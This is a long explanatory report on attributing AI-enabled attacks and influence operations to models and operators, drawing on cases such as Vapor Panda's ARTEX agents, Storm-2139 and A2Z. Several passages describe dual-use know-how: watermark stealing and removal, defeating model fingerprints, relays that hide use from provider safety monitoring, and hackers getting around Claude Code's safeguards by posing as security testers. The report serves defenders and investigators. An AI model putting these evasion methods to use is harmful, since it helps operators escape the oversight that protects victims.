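CrowdStrike had both agent transcripts and evidence from the targets' side in the case of Vapor Panda, a group that it links to China. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarises how CrowdStrike's threat hunters saw attacks from a single controller on entities in at least 14 countries over 11 days, beginning on 17 October 2026. The controller ran ARTEX, an open-source harness for testing networks' defences with several agents at once. It intermittently exposed the group's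 tools, target files and agent transcripts. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts, so it could compare what the agents recorded with what it had seen them do. Neither CrowdStrike's account nor the press report that Bot Mutiny drew on cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and refers to the other model only as "another commercial LLM". Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, calls the second model "unidentified", but CrowdStrike may have known the name and left it out. Trent also notes that the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in one intrusion. A provider would have a good chance of finding an account that sent that much text if someone told it when to look.

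Investigators who don't have the controller can examine only the victims' systems. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked intrusions in which autonomous agents used standard hacking tools but left distinct traces. Such traces can be good evidence that an agent was involved, but they are less useful for identifying the model, because one harness can use several models.

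### Watermarks and provenance data

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider adds to a model's output. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words or parts of words. In a typical text watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine which candidates get a slight preference. Someone with the key can then detect the watermark by counting how often the text contains the preferred choices. Dathathri, See, Ghaisas and colleagues at Google (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested a version of this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses.

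A strong watermark is good evidence that the text came from a system that used the watermark's key, but it does not identify the customer. The provider usually keeps the key secret, so outsiders depend on the provider to run the test or offer a public detector.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, which contain few word choices to count. Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, found that after people paraphrased watermarked text, detecting the watermark took about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Few phishing emails are that long. Code is also difficult because it has to work, which leaves less freedom in word choice.

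A watermark may also be forged. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes how querying models revealed enough about several watermarks to imitate or remove them. The queries cost under $50, and the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. An operator could use the same approach to make a text look like a competitor's work, though there is little sign that anyone does.

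Open-weight models are harder to watermark because the user controls how the model chooses its words and can leave the watermark out. A developer can instead train the watermark into the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2025) tested such methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* and found that they did not reliably survive common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing one. A watermark in Cedar might help show that the model wrote the freight gang's emails if the gang ran it unmodified.

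Images and videos can also carry hidden watermarks and provenance data, a signed record attached to the file that identifies the tool that made it. Anyone can read the record with free software, and the signature is hard to fake. But a screenshot does not copy the record, and many social networks remove it from uploads, so its absence is almost no evidence of where an image came from. An "AI-generated" label on a website, like those on the cartoons of the Japanese prime minister, is weaker evidence than a provenance record because it does not name the generator.

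### Operators' statements

Investigators find operators' claims about their models in prompts, on criminal forums and in police interviews. The status report that mentioned DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 is an example. Such a claim proves only that someone made it, and perhaps that they believed it. It can still be valuable if it includes a detail investigators can check, such as a server address or a payment.

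Sellers have a motive to mislead. Many advertise their own "uncensored" chatbots to criminals but only have a commercial or open-weight model with special instructions. Researchers at the security firm Cato Networks found in 2025 that two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT were using Grok, from the company xAI, and Mixtral. They got the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, which identified the underlying models. A customer could therefore sincerely tell the police that he had used WormGPT without naming the actual model.

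### The style of text and code

Google relied on style in May 2026, when it reported that it believed criminals had developed a zero-day exploit with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication, the second check at login, on a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The criminals planned to use it on many targets, but Google worked with the maker to fix the flaw and may have prevented the attacks.

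Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into a weapon. It gave these features of the script as examples:

- a large number of explanatory notes of the kind found in teaching material
- an invented CVSS score, the standard rating of a flaw's severity
- a tidy, textbook layout, with detailed help menus and a neat set of definitions for coloured text

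The severity score is the strongest of these clues. A flaw that nobody has reported has no official score, and a criminal has little reason to make one up for a private tool. The notes and help menus are weaker evidence because careful programmers write them too. Together, these features are good evidence that a model wrote much of the script.

They are weaker evidence of who found the flaw, because a person could have discovered it and then asked a model for the code. Google's argument that AI was involved in the discovery depends on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had added an exception that contradicted the login check, and Google argues that language models are good at noticing such contradictions, while conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. But people have always found these mistakes by reading code, so the evidence that AI helped find the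 flaw is weaker than the evidence that it wrote the code.

Google said it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but it did not explain how it ruled Gemini out or name another model. Its opinion on Gemini carries more weight than an outsider's would, because only Google can search Gemini's records for similar code. The listed features do not help identify which of the other models was used, because most of them write code with plenty of notes and help menus.

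The same report links AI to two malware families aimed at Ukrainian organisations, based on their coding style. CANFAIL contains comments explaining that certain blocks of its code are unused, which someone hiding malicious code would be unlikely to point out. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times for no apparent purpose. Google concluded that a model had written the filler code in both, but again did not name the model.

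Writing style can be a useful lead when someone else has logs to check it against. The security firm Volexity inferred from oddities in phishing emails that a group it calls UTA0388 was using a language model, and OpenAI's account records supported the inference. Without such records, an investigator has to rely on statistics.

### Identifying a model from its outputs

Models from different companies write in recognisably different ways. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier identified which model wrote the remaining answers with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

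Word choice explained much of the difference, but not all of it. When another model paraphrased or translated the answers, and the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the new versions, accuracy fell only to about 91%. When the other model summarised the answers instead, accuracy fell to about 58%. What a model mentions, and in what order, seems to persist when the wording changes.

The result for code is similar. For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray, Cherif, Dubniczky and colleagues had eight models write 32,000 C programs. Their classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two models from the same company, with 97.6% accuracy, and five models from different families with 95.4% accuracy.

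These scores are better than an investigator should expect in a real case. The researchers knew that each sample came from one of five models, and a classifier with five possible answers will pick one of them even if a sixth model wrote the text. In a case like Google's exploit, the candidates would include dozens of models, their older versions and any number of private variants. The researchers also had plenty of training samples, while an investigator may have a single script that a person has edited. Distillation can also make one model write like another, so text that resembles Claude's might come from a model trained on Claude's outputs.

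An investigator can do better with a system that is still running. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sends a small set of questions that different models answer differently. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even when developers had given the models different instructions or connected them to documents. If the freight gang had a chatbot answering its victims' replies, the police could try this on the chatbot, but not on emails the gang had already sent.

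### Tracing a modified open-weight model

Operators can fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on their own examples) and rename it. An investigator may then want to know which published model it came from.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model derives from another, without access to the weights. They give the suspect model and a possible parent the same prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so they measure that rate too. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than unrelated models do, they conclude that one probably derives from the other. They tried the method on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters from public collections.

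About 90% to 95% of the family links the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the links that existed. It missed some descendants because fine-tuning had changed their answers too much. Many open-weight models that operators use today are far larger than those in the experiment.

The evidence is much stronger when investigators have the weights themselves, for example from a seized disk. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the trained weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang, 2025) compares two models' weights and calculates how likely they would be to resemble each other so closely if their developers had trained them separately. The method identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models (210 pairs). It still worked after long fine-tuning, and a second version worked after someone had deliberately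 rearranged the weights or retrained individual layers.

Some developers instead secretly train a model to give a particular answer to a particular question. This is useful against a company that copies a model carelessly, but less so against someone trying to hide. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente, Kaz and colleagues (2025) defeated ten such schemes while keeping the models useful.

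None of these methods shows what a model was used for. If the police find a fine-tuned model on the gang's server, they can establish with near certainty that it was derived from Cedar, but they may still not know whether it was used to write the emails.

### How much a positive test is worth

A classifier's accuracy differs from the probability that its answer is right in a particular case, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a police laboratory has a test for text written by Cedar. The test detects 90% of the emails that Cedar wrote and wrongly flags 5% of other emails. The laboratory estimates from earlier cases that Cedar writes 10% of fraudulent emails of this kind. The test flags an email from the freight gang.

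Out of 1,000 such emails, Cedar would have written 100, and the test would detect 90 of them. It would also give a false alarm for 45 of the other 900. There are 135 positive results, of which 90 are correct, so the probability that Cedar wrote the gang's email is 90 ÷ 135, or about 67%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in symbols:

P(Cedar | positive) = (0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.67

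The 10% is called the prior, meaning the probability before the test. It matters as much as the test does.

| Prior probability that Cedar wrote the email | After a positive test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

Other evidence can change the prior. If the model-hosting site's records link the gang to a download of Cedar, the laboratory might start from 50%, and a positive test would then be fairly convincing. If it knows only that the gang could have used any of a hundred models, 1% would be more reasonable, and a positive test would probably be wrong.

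Paraphrasing can make a positive result less reliable in two ways. First, if the gang runs its emails through another program, the test might detect only 60% of Cedar's work. A positive result would still mean a 57% chance that Cedar wrote the emails, because false alarms would not increase. Second, if fraudsters in general use Cedar to reword emails that other models wrote, the test may detect Cedar's style in those too. If that raised the false alarm rate to 30%, a positive result would mean only an 18% chance that Cedar wrote the emails.

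Testing more emails helps, but only to a limited extent, because the test's mistakes probably aren't independent. If they were, two positive results would raise the probability from 10% to 97%. But the gang may have used the same instructions for every email, and if those instructions make some other model write like Cedar, the test could be wrong about all 200,000.

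## Resold access, stolen keys and self-hosted weights

A provider's logs are usually the best evidence of which model an operator used. But if the operator reaches the model through an intermediary, the provider may see the prompts and connect them with the wrong customer. No provider sees the prompts when the operator self-hosts an open-weight model.

### One request and the records it leaves

In the freight example, the gang bought access to Birch's coding model from a reseller. Suppose the reseller gets the model from a cloud platform that sells it alongside other services. The gang's software sends the reseller a request for help with the gang's mailing program. The reseller checks that the gang has paid, replaces the gang's key with its own and forwards the request. The cloud platform checks the reseller's key, runs the model and charges the reseller. The answer comes back by the same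 route.

| Party | Identity it can log | Content it can log |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The gang's username, payment and connection address | Every prompt and answer, if it chooses to keep them |
| Cloud platform | The reseller's account, payment and server address | Prompts and answers, usually for a limited time |
| Birch (developer) | Perhaps none | Perhaps none, if the model runs on the platform's servers |

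To trace the request back to the gang, an investigator needs the cloud platform's record, which names the reseller, and then the reseller's own record from the same moment. If the reseller kept no records, the investigator can't trace the request any further. If the reseller serves 500 customers with one key, they look to the platform like a single busy customer with a strange mix of tasks. A ban would cut off all 500, and the gang could buy access elsewhere the same day.

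Records also expire. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access, states that when the company sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, it stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days under the customer's account. Staff can read only those that an automated system has flagged, and some customers with sensitive data get permission to turn the storage off. If a freight company took six weeks to notice a false invoice, a platform with the same rules might still know who the reseller was but no longer have the text.

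### The market for access

A stolen API key points to the business that lost it, and a shared account points to whoever opened it. An account that a program registered may not point to a real person.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described China-linked hacking groups seeking such access. One, which Google calls UNC6201, tried to use a public script that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script is meant to bypass checks that a human is signing up. Another group, UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models.

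Pooling can spread one person's work across several accounts at three companies and leave fragments of several people's work in each account. Google warns that this kind of software can hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring, and suggests that providers look for the network infrastructure that such relays use. Providers could then learn that an account is behind a relay, but not who is using it.

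The relay itself may have more complete records than any one provider. Google lists programs that manage groups of relays and include logging and quota monitoring. If police seized a relay, they might find in one place what Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each hold in part. Routing services also have many legitimate users, such as developers who want to compare models or pay a single bill, so traffic from a relay is not evidence of a crime.

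Stolen keys can give an operator access to several providers at once. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which many businesses use to connect their programs to different companies' models. The group planted code that stole passwords and keys, and Google warned that the attack could expose many AI keys. A business that uses LiteLLM may keep keys for several providers together, so a thief could use all of those providers' models under that business's name.

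Other operators can buy access. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller on criminal forums who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another who advertised many models through one service. Both were new to the forums, but they quickly attracted interest and other members endorsed them. Sophos warns that many of the claims in such posts are unverified.

OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give vetted security professionals accounts with fewer restrictions, because defenders need help with work that looks like hacking. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports that one seller advertised such accounts for $140 at first and later for as much as $600, and that another forum member claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims. If the accounts are genuine, a hacker's requests would look to the provider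 like approved security work by someone it had vetted.

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) describe a similar market in connection with distillation. They say Chinese AI companies buy access to American models through proxies known as "transfer stations" and use routing services that automatically obscure information about the user. When a provider blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another, so a provider could ban an account and see the activity stop while the same requests continued through a cloud platform. The agencies recommend comparing activity across providers, cloud platforms and routing services, because the companies deliberately spread their requests among them.

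### Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit concerns a network the company calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images on Azure with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. It investigated and found that the keys had been stolen from customers that included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members of the network collected exposed credentials from public sources. However, the amended complaint, filed the same day, alleges systematic theft but says that Microsoft does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys.

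According to the complaint, users entered a description of the image they wanted into a simple program, which sent it to a relay server. The relay passed the description to Azure with a stolen key, so Azure's customer records would have identified the companies that owned the keys. The relay also logged prompts and saved copies of the images on a server at Amazon Web Services. The network made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

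The images carried provenance data naming Azure's OpenAI service, but the network's software could replace this with its own label. Someone who found a relabelled image online could not easily have traced it to Azure.

Microsoft sorts the network into people who wrote the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them. Some of the suppliers also offered other companies' models. The complaint says one supplier's relay worked with Google's cloud platform, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Two others had relays for Azure and several other companies' AI services. Azure's logs would not show what users made with the other companies' services.

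Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that a federal judge in Virginia authorised the company to seize a website that Microsoft called instrumental to the scheme. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that the lawsuit became public in January.

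The publicity produced new evidence. Microsoft was monitoring channels the network used and saw people there guessing who the defendants were. One post said a member known as "Fiz" had leaked a real first name on two code-sharing sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name. Others posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers then received emails about the case, including several from suspected members who blamed one another.

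Accusations like these are unreliable on their own, because a rival or an accomplice has reasons to lie, but they are more useful as leads that an investigator can check. Microsoft attributes its identifications to "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the legal process for obtaining evidence from other parties). Its evidence also included code repositories published under some of the same aliases.

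On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to refile them. The company said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad.

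Seven alleged users remained unnamed. Microsoft knew four by their aliases and placed the other three in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Those three had apparently gained access without making anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

The early court orders helped Microsoft stop the activity, but the court issued them without deciding whether Microsoft's allegations were true. The case also shows that model attribution can be much easier than actor attribution. Microsoft could identify the model from its own records because its service had produced the images. It took seven months to name any of the people, even with help from a court and from suspects who talked.

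### When one company sells another's model

OpenAI developed DALL-E, but Microsoft found the misuse, investigated it and sued. Its complaint lists OpenAI among the companies that the defendants harmed. This division made sense because Microsoft ran the model on its own servers, had the accounts, keys and prompts, and could ask a customer whether a suspicious request was theirs.

The company that holds the customer's account should normally lead the investigation, because it can preserve the logs before they expire, suspend a stolen key and warn its owner. The developer still needs to know, because an operator who loses access on one cloud can go to another or to the developer directly. If the developer receives examples of the prompts, it can search its own records for them and ask the other companies that sell access to its model to do the same.

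A reseller complicates attribution because the cloud platform's customer is not the person who wrote the prompts. Under the agreement quoted in Microsoft's complaint, customers are responsible for what their users do and may not rent out the service. A platform with such terms could demand the reseller's records as a condition of keeping the account open. This might work with an established business that sold access to someone who misused it, but someone reselling stolen keys has no agreement for the platform to end.

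If a legitimate customer has turned off Azure's prompt storage, that customer may be the only one who has the prompts. An investigation then depends on whether the customer kept them and is willing to search them.

### Self-hosted models

A company can do even less about the gang's use of Cedar. If a security firm tells Cedar's developer it has discovered that the gang used the model to write the emails, the developer has no account to ban, no logs to search and no way to withdraw the gang's copy. It could put stronger safeguards in the next version, but the gang would not have to download it.

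The cloud company that rented the gang its server has payment and connection records. It may also know how much data went in and out and whether the server had the specialised chips that large models need, though renting those chips is weak evidence because they have many other uses. The company could copy the server's disk for the police, but only if they asked before the gang deleted it. If the gang rented through a reseller or with a stolen card, the cloud company would have the wrong name too. A gang with its own computers would avoid this source of evidence.

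Operators of model-hosting sites can see downloads, but there are far too many for a download alone to be suspicious. In July 2026 the security firm ThreatDown found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", which suggest that the models no longer refuse harmful requests. Users had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. If one download in 10,000 went to a criminal, there would be 2,200 such downloads among the 22 million, and many of the rest would be by researchers, hobbyists and automated programs.

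The records are more useful once investigators have a suspect. They could then ask whether a particular address downloaded Cedar a few days before the first emails. The answer would still be uncertain, because the gang could have copied the file from someone else or downloaded it through a VPN.

### What "a DeepSeek model" can mean

In a threat report, "DeepSeek" may refer to the company's own service, another business that hosts its published weights, or a self-hosted copy. If the report gives only the model's name, investigators can't tell where the model ran, which is the most useful fact for them.

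A model's name can also be misleading about where its weights came from. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models under the name of its reasoning model, R1. They were versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's answers. An investigator who found one on a server could reasonably call it a DeepSeek model, or a Qwen or Llama model, depending on its base.

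Other people modify and rename models as well. Dolphin, which often appears on lists of criminals' preferred models, is a family of modified versions of other developers' models, including Mistral's. An "uncensored" chatbot sold to criminals may also be a commercial model with preset prompts, like the WormGPT version that turned out to be Grok, in which case the commercial model's provider may have records. Investigators can often identify which model a renamed one came from by testing its weights, but only if they can obtain them.

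Distillation makes the question of origin harder still. NSA, CISA and the FBI say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the first release of R1 in January 2025, so it cannot describe that release. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. Even if the list were accurate, an attack with R1 would not be an attack with Claude. Claude might have contributed to R1's abilities, but Anthropic would have no record of the attack, and banning the attacker from Claude would not affect it.

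### Evidence from Chinese hacking groups

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on Chinese state-linked groups' use of AI, in a story republished as NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Its main source was TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm. TeamT5 said it had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. It described three groups:

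| Group | Reported use | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | Writing code to exploit security flaws | DeepSeek |
| Huapi | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email system | A Chinese model, "likely DeepSeek" |
| Teleboyi | Collecting 1,000 internet addresses and mapping a company's domains | DeepSeek |

Scripts and logs are good evidence because they come from the operators' own work. They are also less biased towards commercial services than a provider's telemetry, since attacks using self-hosted models can leave them too. But TeamT5 said it could not always identify the model. It is also unclear from the story whether these groups self-hosted DeepSeek or used the company's service, so DeepSeek may have records of some of the attacks. The company did not respond to Bloomberg.

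TeamT5 also said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. This is weaker evidence because Bloomberg's story gives no number of attacks before or after, and the groups might have hired more people or received new orders over the same period. TeamT5 might also have become better at detecting attacks. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the figure covers AI in general, so it does not measure DeepSeek's contribution.

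TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, attributed the choice of DeepSeek to its ability and weak safeguards. He said Western models were still "highly sought-after" but took more effort to manipulate. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) had reported another case a month earlier, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek's models to attack organisations in Asia.

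Bloomberg's story also covers the misuse of an American model. According to TeamT5, a group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code to move through its systems. The hackers got around Claude Code's safeguards by posing as an engineer doing security tests.

Another security firm, CyCraft, found thousands of screenshots on a shared drive that a Chinese seller of hacking tools had left open to the public. Some showed the seller using ChatGPT to help write software for decrypting a Signal message database from a computer at a Western think tank. Bloomberg reviewed the screenshots. The seller had about ten employees and supplied at least four hacking groups, one of which overlapped with a group that the US Justice Department considers state-backed. Even if OpenAI had traced the account perfectly, it would have found only the seller, and would then have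 needed the seller's sales records to identify its customers.

### Evidence from criminal forums

ReliaQuest found that criminals appear to be shifting towards "uncensored" open-weight models, including Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum members said these models were more predictable than commercial ones and could run privately, and they liked that no provider could cut them off mid-task. One Russian-speaking user complained that GPT models had been unusable "for a long time now" because of their restrictions.

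ReliaQuest's forum review says that criminals' preference "appears to be shifting", and that leading commercial models still attract people who want better output or deep research. But the company's press release, ReliaQuest (2026), says that the preference "has shifted". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the review quotes individual posts but does not count how many people preferred each kind of model.

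Forum posts also may not reflect what people actually use, since someone whose request was just refused has more reason to post than someone whose commercial model works. Sophos points out that some criminals may stay out of these discussions and experiment quietly. It also found a forum member promoting a free hacking assistant that runs entirely on the user's computer, but the promotion doesn't show that anyone used it in an attack.

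ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026) also studied real incidents. The signs of AI were small traces such as code structure, comment style and the speed at which attackers set up new sites. The firm says such traces mean something only in context. They rarely identify the model, so they cannot confirm that attackers have moved to open weights.

A larger study, BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026*, analysed more than 7,400 forum and Telegram posts that mentioned AI. The larger sample gives a better picture of what criminals discuss, but it is still limited as evidence of what they do.

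### How large is the blind spot?

Providers find much of the misuse they report by examining their own telemetry, and a self-hosted open-weight model sends them none. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* calls the result a "major visibility gap for defenders". On attackers' motives, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, asked at a conference in August 2026 why someone carrying out a complex attack would want to do it where others might be watching, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

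Operators who self-host also give up less ability than they once did. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading commercial ones. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses an attack that used closed models and argues that a locally hosted model would now be good enough.

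It is hard to estimate how many operators have moved to self-hosted models. Flashpoint's analysts found more than 22 million posts mentioning AI toolkits in 3.9 petabytes of material, much of it from criminal forums and private channels. They concluded that much of the tooling has since disappeared from public view as criminals run models privately, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). The disappearance is consistent with self-hosting, but criminals might also be talking less because the tools have become ordinary or because they know that security firms read the forums.

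Sceptics can reply that closed models still appear widely in recorded attacks. The four groups whose servers CrowdStrike examined used Claude as well as DeepSeek, and Bloomberg's story includes ChatGPT and Claude Code. Transmit Security cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. However, mentions are a poor measure of use, especially for ChatGPT, because many people use its name for any chatbot.

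Recorded attacks are also a biased sample. Suppose 50 gangs use closed models and 50 self-host. If investigators find 20 of the gangs using closed models but only 2 of those self-hosting, closed models will account for 20 of the 22 recorded cases, or 91%, although only half the gangs use them. This bias is strongest in reports that providers write from their own logs. It is weaker when researchers find an attacker's server or files, because these can reveal either kind of model. Researchers have found closed models in use this way, so self-hosting has clearly not replaced them, but such discoveries are too few and too dependent on attackers' mistakes to establish how often attackers use each kind.

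Cost also limits self-hosting. TeamT5 had not recorded any attack with Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese open-weight model, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. Instead of buying the hardware, an operator could run such a model through a hosting company, as EvilTokens did with Llama, but the company could then ban the operator's account.

A self-hosted operation also leaves traces outside the model. The freight gang still needs email accounts, domains and a way to receive money, and its victims have the emails it sent. The gang's server may also hold a fuller record than any provider would. If police seized it before the gang wiped it, they might be able to read every prompt and answer in order. If the gang had instead sent the same work to three providers through two resellers, police might need records from five companies, and some of those records could have expired.

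## Linking one operator's accounts at several companies

Investigators have to identify the freight gang's records at each company before they can combine them. Alder has a throwaway email address for the gang, and Birch knows only the reseller. Neither has the gang's name, so investigators need something else that appears in both companies' records.

### The matching procedure

An investigator usually starts with a cluster, which is a set of accounts at one provider that seem to belong to the same operator. The investigator then lists the evidence that another company might also have seen. Email addresses, phone numbers and usernames are the most direct clues. Domains and server addresses reveal the operator's infrastructure. Texts, images and code from the accounts may turn up elsewhere, and the operator's working hours and targets may resemble those in another company's case.

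Anthropic combined several of these clues when it investigated LKM Company, a French advertising agency. About 70 seemingly independent news websites ran from a single hosting deployment and had domains registered from France within a ten-week period. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced the sites to one Claude account and then published the deployment's identifier so that other companies could search for it.

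Investigators can also start from another company's findings. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes an investigation that began with indicators in a Meta threat report and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes a case in which Microsoft had already reported some of an Iranian operation's websites when OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts used to write articles for them. OpenAI shared what it knew, and Meta confirmed that an Instagram account in the case was connected to an Iranian network.

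A match is stronger evidence if it would rarely happen by chance. Suppose the freight gang stops using the reseller and opens its own account with Birch. Birch has flagged 1,000 accounts for possible fraud, and one of them is the gang's. Alder sends Birch four facts about its own cluster. For each fact, Birch estimates how likely a match would be if an account belonged to the gang and how likely it would be if the account belonged to someone else. The likelihood ratio is the first estimate divided by the second.

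| Match with Alder's cluster | If the account is the gang's | If it is someone else's | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active during the same eight hours | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Prompts in the same language | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Questions about freight companies | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| Mentions the gang's unpublished mail domain | 50% | 0.001% | 50,000 |

Before Birch checks anything, the odds that a particular account is the gang's are 1 to 999. If the account matches on hours, language and targets, Birch multiplies the three ratios to get 1,080. The odds become 1,080 to 999, or a probability of about 52%. The domain alone would raise the probability to 98%.

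Even the 52% is too high if the clues overlap. People who write in the same language often live in the same time zones, so matching hours add little evidence once the language matches. If the ratio for matching hours is only 1.2, the probability falls to 30%.

The domain is useful for linking accounts only while it is secret. Once a security firm publishes it, analysts and journalists will paste it into chatbots to ask about it, and some of their accounts may end up on Birch's list. If one in 200 of the other flagged accounts had mentioned the domain, a match on the domain alone would mean only a 9% chance that the account was the gang's.

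Investigators rarely know exactly how common a clue is, but they still have to estimate it. Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN exit node in two of three linked operations by Chinese security bodies. Many unrelated customers can share an exit node, so the match was only a lead, which Anthropic used to map the operators' wider activity.

Investigators should state separately how confident they are that the accounts are linked and how confident they are about who operates them. In another Chinese case, two clusters of accounts produced briefings on dissidents for government officials. Anthropic had high confidence that the same actor was behind both clusters, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor working for government clients.

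### A2Z and Anthropic's 2025 influence case

OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a network that used OpenAI's API to write comments for fake accounts on X and Facebook. Many of the comments praised Azerbaijan, which gave the operation its name. Others promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to invest, supported the National Rally in France or criticised Donald Trump. OpenAI thought this mixture might mean a business was running the network for clients.

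The operators used AI to write the fake accounts' biographies, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies. OpenAI identified around 150 accounts, the most popular of which had 222 followers on X. After OpenAI cut off the network in early June 2024, these accounts stopped posting, but some resumed in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but they did not come from OpenAI's models.

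Anthropic's first threat report, in 2025, described a network that sold influence as a service. Its more than 100 personas engaged with thousands of real accounts, according to Candid.Technology. The personas promoted clients' views for or against European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests. Claude wrote content and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The activity resembled a state campaign, but investigators found no affiliation with a government.

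In October 2025 OpenAI linked Anthropic's case to the actor behind A2Z and credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" with making the connection possible. OpenAI described the link in two sentences of an executive summary, without giving a shared indicator or a confidence level, or saying whether the companies also exchanged unpublished material.

According to the published descriptions, both networks appeared to be commercial, had hundreds of personas, or close to it, and used a model to manage accounts as well as write for them. Both also took an interest in the UAE. But other influence-for-hire firms could fit the same description. Azerbaijan is not among the client interests that Candid.Technology lists, and Iran and Kenya are not among A2Z's main themes, though a firm could easily have gained and lost clients between the two cases.

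An outsider could conclude from these similarities only that the cases might be related. OpenAI had better evidence, including its list of A2Z's social media accounts. If Anthropic had found Claude writing for an account on that list, the match would be very strong, but OpenAI does not disclose whether this happened. Its conclusion is probably right, because it had records from the first case and a detailed account of the second, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

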